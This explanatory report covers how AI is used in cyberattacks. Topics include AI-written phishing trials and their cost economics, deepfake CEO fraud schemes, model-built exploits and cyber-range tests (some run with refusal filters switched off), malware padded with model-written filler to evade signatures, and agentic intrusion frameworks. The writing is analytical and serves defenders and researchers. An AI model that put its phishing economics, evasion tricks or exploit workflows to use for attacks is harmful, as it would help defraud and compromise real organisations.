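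Confidential computing protects data from whoever controls the server. Programs normally need their data unencrypted in memory, where an intruder who has taken over the machine can read it. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that even the server's administrator cannot see. The processor also produces a signed statement of what software is running, which a customer can check before sending anything. Nvidia has supported this on data-centre GPUs since its H100. Confidential computing would help against an intruder who broke out of a neighbouring container, but not against a malicious package inside the protected program, which can read the same data as the program.

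Physical access to a server can defeat confidential computing. In October 2025, academic researchers connected equipment that cost less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. They could then forge the signed statements that customers use to check that a server is protected, including those that customers of Nvidia's GPUs rely on. Customers therefore still have to trust anyone with physical access to the server.

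### Guidance for builders and how far they follow it

Much official guidance recommends the measures that LiteLLM lacked. Google's 2023 Secure AI Framework (SAIF) lists common risks and suggests controls for each. Google's analysts use two of its categories to describe the attacks on LiteLLM and OpenClaw: "Insecure Integrated Component", where a system includes a compromised part, and "Rogue Actions", where someone abuses an AI system's high permissions. Google adds that each agent should have a known human controller, limited powers and observable actions.

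OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of web security flaws, publishes a list of the top ten risks for language-model applications and, since December 2025, another for agents. Both include supply chain attacks. The list for agents also warns against giving an agent more autonomy than its task needs. Kiribuchi and colleagues find the language-model list clear and practical but say it gives limited insight into what attackers can do. A small team could read either list in an afternoon, and that brevity is probably more useful to the team than completeness.

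The US and European documents are aimed more at whole organisations. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adds AI-specific priorities to the agency's cybersecurity framework. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A standard from the European standards body ETSI has 13 principles, which range from design to the disposal of old models and data. Developers who follow it keep track of their components and must be able to justify using a poorly documented model. Like the other documents, ETSI's standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

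There is little evidence on how many builders follow any of this. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Thirteen percent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those said they lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure covers only about 80 organisations, and it can't show that the controls would have helped without the same figure for organisations whose AI systems were not breached.

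There is even less evidence that the guidance works. There appears to be no study comparing break-ins at companies that follow one of these documents with break-ins at similar companies that don't. Individual measures have better support, such as pinning in the LiteLLM case and error correction against Rowhammer. The LiteLLM case also suggests that a company can adopt much of the advice and still fail because of exceptions to it. An auditor who visited in early October would have found signed releases and a strict approval rule, and might easily have missed a leaked key that somebody had marked for revocation in May.

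## AI in phishing, voice cloning and impersonation

Many intrusions and frauds begin by deceiving a person. In phishing, an attacker sends a message that seems to come from someone trustworthy and asks the recipient to click a link, reveal a password or pay money. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. Both long predate language models, as does phoning an accounts department and pretending to be the boss. AI can make these deceptions more convincing, which matters most against valuable targets. It also makes nearly all of them cheaper, so people who were previously not worth the effort become targets.

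### What a model contributes at each step

An attacker first has to find out whom to deceive. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen attackers ask AI models for the organisation charts of large companies' finance, security and human resources departments. One attacker tried to learn the exact make and model of a target's computer, and asked for photographs of the target using it. Such research helps attackers because people respond to messages about things they care about. *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, a 2026 paper on simulated phishing, describes a 2017 experiment on 7,225 undergraduates. On average, 13.3% clicked the link in a simulated phishing email, but 37.3% clicked when the email threatened their course registration.

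The model can then write the message fluently in any widely spoken language, so bad grammar no longer gives a foreign attacker away. It can also include details about the recipient, though poor personalisation can arouse suspicion. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 emails that AI had written using public social media data. Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

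In romance-baiting, scammers befriend someone by text over several weeks and then steer them towards a fake investment site. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from this trade, many of them trafficked into compounds in Southeast Asia by criminal syndicates. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to translate messages, polish drafts and suggest replies based on the chat so far. No interviewee described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers still cost less than API access, and managers reserved the final stage, taking the money, for senior staff.

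To imitate a voice, a model turns a recording of someone speaking into a numerical description of how they sound, then generates new speech to match. A short clip from an interview may be enough. The attacker can type the words, or speak them and have software convert the voice during the call. Face-swapping software tracks the attacker's expression and head movements in each video frame and draws another person's face making the same movements. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that senior staff at a telecommunications company kept collecting a departed employee's salary for nearly five years. When human resources asked for an exit interview by video, the staff allegedly had an impostor use an AI program to appear as the employee.

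Software can also conduct an entire phone call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a research system that connects a language model to speech synthesis and a telephone line. In controlled tests, ViKing got people to reveal sensitive information.

### Click rates in controlled trials

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing. The study randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got a generic scam email, and another got a single email that human experts wrote for the whole group. For the other two groups, an AI tool researched each person online and wrote them an individual email. In one of these two groups, a human could correct the emails. The tool found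 accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of personalised AI-written phishing so far, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They targeted all 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Their software searched the web for each email address and used small open-weight models to turn the results into a profile and an email. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 individual emails by hand.

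| Type of email | Clicked in 2024 trial | Clicked in 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% (human-written), 3.7% (AI-written) |
| Tailored by a human | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, corrected by a human | 56% | Not tested |

The 2024 trial was too small to establish that AI had caught up with human experts, though its result is often read that way. With about 25 people in each group, a click rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The trial does show that tailored emails drew far more clicks than the generic one. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment in a journal, so it is not new evidence.

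Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation nearly triples the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because the personalised emails went only to people with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. The researchers also sent each generic email to about 300 people with public information, who clicked more often than those without it. Their average click rates were about 7% for the AI-written email and 5% for the human-written one. Among people with public information, personalisation therefore multiplied clicks by roughly 1.5 to 2. It barely helped with those who had the most information online: 6.3% clicked on the personalised email and 5.6% on the generic AI-written one. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles into vaguer emails.

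The human writer did more than twice as well as the AI in 2026, though the two had tied in 2024. Two likely reasons are that the 2026 trial used much weaker models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and that its human writer tailored each email to one person. Czybik and colleagues treat the human click rate as an upper bound for better models, but there is no obvious reason a model could not beat a person who had seven minutes per email. Staff had also been warned that a phishing exercise was coming. An attacker using a current model against people who expect nothing would probably get a click rate well over 10%.

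Gressel and colleagues tested a longer deception, in which 22 volunteers texted for seven days with two partners they believed were both human. One was an AI agent that made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI. The trial is good evidence that a model can pass as human for a week, but much weaker evidence on whether it would outdo a professional scammer, because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training and they recommended a different app.

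### When a cheaper message makes a target worthwhile

In the 2024 trial, researching a target and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated process cost about four cents. In 2026, the human took seven minutes per email and the AI took 45 seconds, at a cost of about three cents. What this does for an attacker depends on the value of the victim. The expected profit from one email is

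profit = p · q · m − c

where p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q is the chance that a click leads to a payment, m is the amount stolen and c is the cost of the email. The example below uses the click rates and writing times from the 2026 trial. It takes two other figures from Heiding and colleagues: a wage of $5.47 an hour, the Russian average, and a q of 2.35%.

| | Written by hand | Written by AI |
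|---|---|---|
| Cost of one email | $0.64 | $0.03 |
| Chance of a click | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Expected profit if the victim would lose $50 | −$0.35 | $0.09 |
| Expected profit if the victim would lose $10,000 | $56 | $23 |

The AI-written email is less effective than the human's but costs about a twentieth as much. The attacker breaks even at about $13 per victim with AI and about $112 when writing by hand, so only the AI email makes money from a $50 victim. With a $10,000 victim, the cost of writing hardly matters, and the human's email earns more because it is better. If a model wrote as well as the human did, its email would be more profitable in both cases.

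The profits in this example are too high. Heiding and colleagues took the 2.35% from legitimate online marketing because they found no credible figure for fraud. The calculation also leaves out the work that follows a click and the cost of building the software, which they put at about $16,000. With the software cost included, they estimated that an attacker would need roughly 10,000 targets to break even. Coding agents have probably made the software much cheaper to build since then.

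### The Arup fraud and a $129 million case

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup got a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing, but was reassured by a video call on which the financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be present. Everyone else on the call was fake, and the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), discovering the fraud only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police said the criminals had made the video in advance from public footage, so the figures on screen gave instructions but did not really converse. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tracker of 289 reported attacks, rates the use of AI in this attack as confirmed.

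A larger case became public in November 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment of three people whom police had arrested in Spain and the UK. Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies and took about $129 million. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the method:

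1. An employee, often in accounting, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal.
2. In a phone or video call, the group used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face.
3. The employee was told to contact a lawyer at a major law firm, whom the group also impersonated.
4. The "lawyer" gave instructions for wiring the money, which the group then converted into cryptocurrency.

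The lawyer was a second person who confirmed the story to the employee, and he discouraged any real check. Brinsa reports in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that the group had a handwritten script. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement, the scripted answer was that the boss had expected the question and nobody else had signed yet.

Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, lists losses of about $11.5 million at a British technology company and nearly $5 million at a Missouri hospital system. No court has convicted any of the three defendants on these charges, and lawyers for one deny them. The official figure of $129 million is for a fraud that used AI and does not measure how much AI added to it. The script was handwritten, and prosecutors say one defendant played the lawyer himself.

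### Detecting fakes and training staff

Ordinary email filters do badly against tailored messages. When Czybik and colleagues tested a university's commercial filter, it flagged one of 3,949 emails. Language models may do better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails that Heiding and colleagues showed it, with no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail, a rate too high for office use, would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 18 emails. Scams spread over long conversations are even harder to detect, because each message is harmless by itself. The safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tried detected none of the romance-baiting chats.

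Detectors of synthetic voices and video work much better in the laboratory than outside it. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that had circulated online, open-source detectors scored about half as high on a standard accuracy measure as they had on older test sets. Labels that record where a video came from avoid the need to spot a fake, but *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a NIST finding that people shown an incomplete label distrust even genuine content more than people shown no label.

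Staff training has a modest effect at best. In an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, trained staff fell for simulated phishing only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. At the German university, clicks on generic emails fell from 5–7% in 2024 to about 4% in the later trial, which may partly reflect training, but the same workforce clicked on 10% of the personalised emails. Czybik and colleagues recommend including personalised examples in training, which might help more, but they did not test this.

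### Login and payment rules

Phishing-resistant login protects an account even when a convincing email lures the user to a fake site. A passkey or hardware security key holds a separate secret for each website and uses it only at that site's real address, so the fake site gets nothing an attacker can reuse. Codes sent by text message are weaker because a victim can type one into a fake site and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one. Google reported in 2019 that text-message codes had stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while no user who relied only on security keys had fallen victim. Secure login does not stop a criminal from tricking an employee who has logged in properly into sending a payment.

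Payments need confirmation through a second channel, such as a call to the chief executive on a number already in the company's directory. A number supplied in the suspicious message is useless because it may lead to the fraudster. Asking a question that only the real person could answer can also work. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive reportedly exposed a cloned voice by asking which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier. No one seems to have measured how often such checks prevent fraud. They probably work best when they are compulsory, because employees who have to follow a rule don't need to worry about seeming to distrust the boss.

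Approval rules bring in someone who was not on the call. Brinsa reports that in the 2026 case, an employee at a New York investment bank authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it. One blocked transfer is weak evidence that such rules work, but they do force criminals to deceive a second person, whose job is to ask questions.

Attackers can get around approval rules by changing the records approvers rely on. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes a warning from India's national cybersecurity agency about attackers who altered business records or approval relationships, then sent payments through the normal process without raising an alert. A company therefore has to check changes to bank details and lists of approvers as carefully as the payments.

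## AI that finds software flaws and writes attack code

An attacker who cannot fool an employee can look for a flaw in the company's software instead. Finding an unknown flaw and writing code to exploit it often took specialists weeks. AI models can now do much of that work, and the best models of late 2026 have found unknown flaws in widely used software without being told where to look.

### How a model looks for a flaw

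A model looks for a vulnerability in roughly the way a human researcher does. It reads the program's code, guesses where it could go wrong, runs a test and checks the result. The scaffolding gives the model the source code, a machine to run the program on, and tools that show what the program is doing in memory.

Suppose a program opens image files. It reads the picture's size from the file, sets aside that much memory, and then copies pixels into it until the file ends. An AI model examining the code finds no check that the pixels will fit, so a file with more pixels than it declares might overwrite whatever lies next in memory. The model makes such a file and opens it with the program. If the program crashes, the model checks where, because an unrelated crash would not confirm the flaw. If nothing happens, the model returns to the code, perhaps finds a check it had missed, and tries another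 idea.

The test matters because models often make plausible but false claims about code. A wrong guess wastes little effort if a test exposes it, so an attacker can let a model make thousands of guesses.

Two older methods also automate the search. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Static analysis examines the code without running it and looks for known dangerous patterns, such as text from a web form that reaches a database command unchecked. Either method might well find the flaw in the image program. Both do much worse when the program runs smoothly but its code implements a bad decision.

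The two-step login flaw that criminals planned to exploit in 2026 was of this kind. Google Threat Intelligence Group traces it to a developer's assumption about what the program could trust, which was written into the code as a fixed exception. In an invented example, a program asks everyone for a second code except people whose request carries the label "internal", but anybody can add that label. A fuzzer would miss this flaw because no input makes the program crash, and a static analyser would miss it because the code contains no dangerous command. A model can read both the rule and the exception and detect that the exception defeats the rule. Google's analysts think the leading models are good at spotting such contradictions but still struggle with the complicated permission rules in large companies' software.

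Attackers also try to make models better at finding software flaws. Google's analysts saw some attackers experiment with an add-on for Anthropic's coding tool that draws on more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which the Chinese bug-reporting platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on puts past cases in the model's input without changing the model's weights. These cases steer the model towards logic flaws that it might otherwise miss.

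### From a flaw to a working attack

Finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. In the image example, the attacker has a file that crashes a program, which is a nuisance at most. To take over the computer, the attacker must control what the extra pixels overwrite so that the program runs the attacker's instructions. That requires knowing exactly how the program arranges its memory.

Standard defences make software flaws harder to exploit. Address randomisation loads a program at an unpredictable place in memory each time, so an attacker who can redirect the program doesn't know where to send it. A stack canary is a secret value next to sensitive data, and the program stops if the value has changed. A sandbox confines a program, so an attacker who takes control of it still cannot reach the rest of the machine. An attacker with a working exploit still has to deliver it to a real company,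 which may run a different version of the software, block the connection or notice the attempt.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 built an exploit for V8, the component that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model started from five lines of code that produced only a harmless error message in the released version of V8. It worked out that V8 was treating one kind of object as another, and found a variant that read slightly past the end of an object in memory. It built on this to read any of the program's memory, learned where everything was, and made V8 run a command that should have been inaccessible. The researchers had switched off two defences, address randomisation and V8's sandboxes. When they switched them back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer complete the attack.

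### The ExploitGym test

ExploitGym tests the middle step, turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Academic researchers designed it, with feedback from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It contains 898 tasks built on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers.

In each task, the model gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It does not get the fix, which would point to the cause. The target machine holds a secret text that the model can reach only by running code without permission. After the model submits the text, an AI judge reads the record of the attempt and checks whether the model used the intended flaw. In a sample of 58 attempts, one AI judge agreed with human experts on all 58 and another agreed on 56.

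In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the standard defences off. The developers also switched off the filters that normally block such requests. With OpenAI's filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task. The table's last column shows how many of its successes each model could repeat with the standard defences on.

| Model | Successes out of 898 | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Successes with defences on |
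|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, but more than a quarter of those written by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, still worked. The models' results differed most on the kernel. Many programs share the kernel's memory at once, which makes its layout hard to predict, and some kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control.

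GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average and succeeded in 120 of 898 tasks, so each working exploit cost roughly $260, including failed attempts. That is very little for work that few people can do, although most of these exploits would fail against a computer with normal defences.

The table's success counts also exclude attacks that used a different flaw from the one in the task. Mythos Preview obtained the secret text in 226 tasks, 69 of them through a different flaw, and GPT-5.5 did so in 210, 90 of them through a different flaw. Usually the model had come across a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases it rejected the given flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can find flaws independently, but the tasks use old versions of software, so the models may have learned about these flaws from reports published since.

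The score of 157 out of 898 is also hard to interpret as a proportion, because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. All the runs combined, including some of six hours, solved 239 tasks. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, whereas the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes. An attacker willing to run Mythos Preview for longer would therefore get more out of it than the table suggests. The tasks do not cover Windows, iPhones or Android, and the models had no specialised tools for writing exploits.

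### Newer models on known and unknown flaws

Scores have risen quickly since May. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures of 48.5% on ExploitGym for the new model and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Mythos Preview's 157 successes in May come to 17.5%, but OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts, so the comparison between its own two models is safer. If OpenAI ran all 898 tasks, its new model solved about 435, far more than all the models in the earlier study combined. Many of the tasks that no model solved in May would then have been difficult rather than impossible.

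OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber, one of the strongest models, work through known Linux vulnerabilities. It triggered 1,724 of them and wrote working exploits for 948 of those, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol had written 166 exploits with the same scaffolding.

These figures all come from the company that sells the model. The Firefox results have some outside support because Mozilla, which makes the browser, assessed the model's findings. According to OpenAI, Mozilla rated 81 previously unknown flaws as high severity and began fixing them soon after receiving the reports.

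The security company Irregular tests models on current hardware and software from ordinary suppliers, without planting any flaws. Its FrontierCyber test has 226 challenges, each with a concrete goal such as running a command on a server. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
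|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the people who predicted the difficulty were evidently not very good at judging what would be hard for a model. This makes the zero in the last row less reassuring than it looks. Neither model could do those particular tasks, but the labels are a poor guide to which tasks models will be able to do next.

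GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in real products. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, which a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape. A third let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the products' makers.

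GPT-6 Astra is hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection. It succeeded in 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 51% for Sol. In the same set of tests, its average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from Sol's 85%. The comparison is rough because there were only 22 exercises in total. Still, an attacker using Astra against a well-monitored company would probably get better exploits without becoming much harder to catch.

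OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. This level describes a model that can independently find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). Irregular agrees that the model could do meaningful harm to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both judgements can be right if "well-defended" covers most carefully run systems and "fully hardened" only the best of them. Neither phrase has a fixed meaning, so the rating depends heavily on which systems the testers choose.

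### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The model must find a way forward from its starting point, combine several weaknesses and recover when something fails. The UK's AI Security Institute builds ranges in which experts arrange computers, services and flaws into a chain that starts when an intruder first gains access to the network.

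In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. A month later, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute needed harder tests and spent five months on one called Zero Energy.

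Zero Energy is a test range that imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberate weak route, so the model has to find a flaw that the builders did not know about. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

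*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours in the title was the fastest run, which cost about $50. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the result does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. But even a 78% success rate would be remarkable at about $168 a run, since RAND's lowest category of attacker, the lone amateur, has up to $1,000 to spend.

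The institute was particularly struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Earlier successes could have come from applying well-known techniques in the right order, but that explanation is less convincing on a network with no planted route.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range had automatic security controls but no staff who watched for intruders and responded. A model could therefore set off alerts for 15 hours without anyone responding, whereas in a real company one alert might lead someone to disconnect the machine. The institute also set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started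 with a foothold inside the network. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could break in from outside, which the institute plans to test separately in the next version.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. These differences could make it easier or harder to attack, since a large network takes longer to explore but usually contains more mistakes. The institute regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test shows only that a model can do at least that much. This is true of the models' technical ability, but the results could easily overstate their chances against a defended company, because the test had no security team.

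Another measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete. Testers time human experts on each task, then find the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months, or grown nearly sixfold a year, since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend implied. The institute warns that the trend describes past results on a narrow set of tasks and is not a forecast.

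Models that anyone can download are some months behind. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi, a Chinese model whose weights came out in November, with Mythos, which Anthropic released in June. They performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones, and neither completed the hardest range. The tests were run with safeguards off, which is closer to real misuse for Kimi than for the OpenAI models, because a criminal who downloads a model can remove its refusals.

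### The criminals' zero-day

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an exploit for a two-step login flaw, the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups had planned to use it together against many victims at once. Google's analysts told the maker of the login software about the flaw and think they may have stopped the attack before it began. The exploit worked only with a valid password, so the attack would have depended on passwords already stolen or phished.

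The evidence that AI was involved comes mainly from the style of the exploit, a Python script. It had many explanatory comments, detailed help menus and very tidy, textbook formatting, which criminals rarely bother with when they write a tool for themselves. The script also gave a severity score for the flaw. That score must have been made up, because official scores come after a flaw is published and this one was still secret. Based on such details, the analysts have high confidence that AI helped both find the flaw and write the exploit, though they do not think the model was Gemini.

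This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found the mistake in the login code and then asked a model to write the exploit, and the result would look the same. The flaw is a contradiction in the program's logic, which a model is better suited to find than a scanner. That supports Google's view, but people find such flaws too. Records of the conversation with the model would settle the question, but only the criminals or the company that runs the model would have them.

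State-backed groups use models on a larger scale, often on flaws that are already public. Google's analysts saw APT45, a group they link to North Korea, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. The analysts consider the resulting collection too large to manage without AI. Some hackers also run AI agents against deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them.

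Old flaws remain useful to attackers because many owners are slow to install fixes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, but that none exploited new weaknesses. The discovery of flaws has sped up far more visibly than their exploitation. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, while experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Defenders do much of this searching. The AI Security Institute, for instance, used models to find a mistake in its own cloud set-up that let attackers impersonate other users.

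The gap between discovery and exploitation has at least two possible explanations. Attackers may have little use for new flaws while old ones and stolen passwords still work. Or they may be exploiting new flaws without anyone noticing, which is more likely for spies than for extortionists, who have to reveal an attack to demand payment.

### Malware with code from a model

Models also write malware, the software that intruders run after they get in. Much of the model-written code that Google's analysts describe is meant to disguise malware. Security software often recognises malware by a signature, a piece of code or a file fingerprint that analysts have seen before. Changing a single character gives a file a new fingerprint, and adding a lot of harmless code can hide the harmful part from both scanners and people. Programmers have used both tricks for decades, but a model can write large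 amounts of plausible filler in seconds.

Hackers whom Google's analysts link to Russia have used two such programs against Ukrainian organisations. CANFAIL contains long stretches of code that comments in the program describe as unused, which suggests that somebody asked a model for filler and left its explanations in place. LONGSTREAM downloads further malware, and its malicious code is mixed in with code for routine administrative tasks, including 32 separate checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time.

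While it is running, HONESTCUE requests code from the Gemini model to disguise its activity, so the version on one victim's machine may not match the version analysts have on file.

None of this camouflage looks very sophisticated. A program that checks for daylight saving time 32 times is unusual, and a defender could search for that repetition. Security software that monitors a program's behavior, such as contacting an unknown server and running whatever comes back, can ignore the filler. Google's analysts describe such efforts as often experimental and give no figures on how many of these programs escaped detection. But the cases they can identify are probably the careless ones. A hacker who deletes the comments and asks for more varied filler leaves much less evidence that a model was involved, so nobody can say what share of new malware comes from models.

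Attackers also use models to help develop software that is not malicious in itself. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices. Google's analysts think the program controls a relay network, which passes traffic through three devices in turn to hide its origin. The supported devices include home routers and mobile hotspots, whose traffic looks like that of ordinary households. Providers can't easily refuse to help with such a program, because many legitimate companies also manage fleets of devices.

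### The lattice cryptography results

A program with no coding mistakes can still be insecure if the mathematics behind its encryption is weak. In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new attack. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). A computer has checked the proofs in all four.

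A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the security of these methods depends on how hard it is to find the grid point closest to a given position. The owner of the secret key has a description of the grid that makes this easy. Everyone else has a less convenient description and, as far as anyone knows, would need an impractical amount of computation. To save space and time, practical systems use structured lattices, whose points follow an additional pattern that might also help an attacker.

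The new attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly with problem size than exponential time. As a simplified example, if an exponential attack needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n and a quasi-polynomial one needs n^(log₂ n), then at n = 256 the first needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the second 2⁶⁴. Real algorithms have additional factors that can make them far slower than these formulas suggest, so such a result can be a major theoretical advance without threatening any system in use.

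The two main US standards for post-quantum cryptography, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, both use structured lattices, so the attack raised concern about them. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break either standard. An algorithm for one structured-lattice problem does not necessarily work on another. NIST, which issues the standards, made its own assessment and said on 3 December that it was still confident in them.

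The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. That advice makes sense because a sufficiently large quantum computer could break the older public-key methods these standards replace, such as RSA, using an algorithm known since 1994.

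## AI agents that carry out intrusions

A working exploit usually gets an intruder onto only one machine, and until 2025 people did nearly all of the work that follows. State-backed hackers and criminals now leave much of that work to AI agents, though in most known cases a person still chooses the victim and monitors the attack.

### How an attacking agent works

Attackers run these agents with agentic offensive frameworks. Many of the frameworks began as tools for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. ARTEX, the best documented of them, contains no model of its own. Its operator connects it to a model from a provider such as DeepSeek and types a goal in ordinary language, such as getting administrator access at a particular company. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, describes planner and worker agents that share what they learn.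 Their work goes roughly like this:

1. A planner splits the goal into tasks, such as listing the company's websites.
2. Workers choose software tools for these tasks, run them and read the results.
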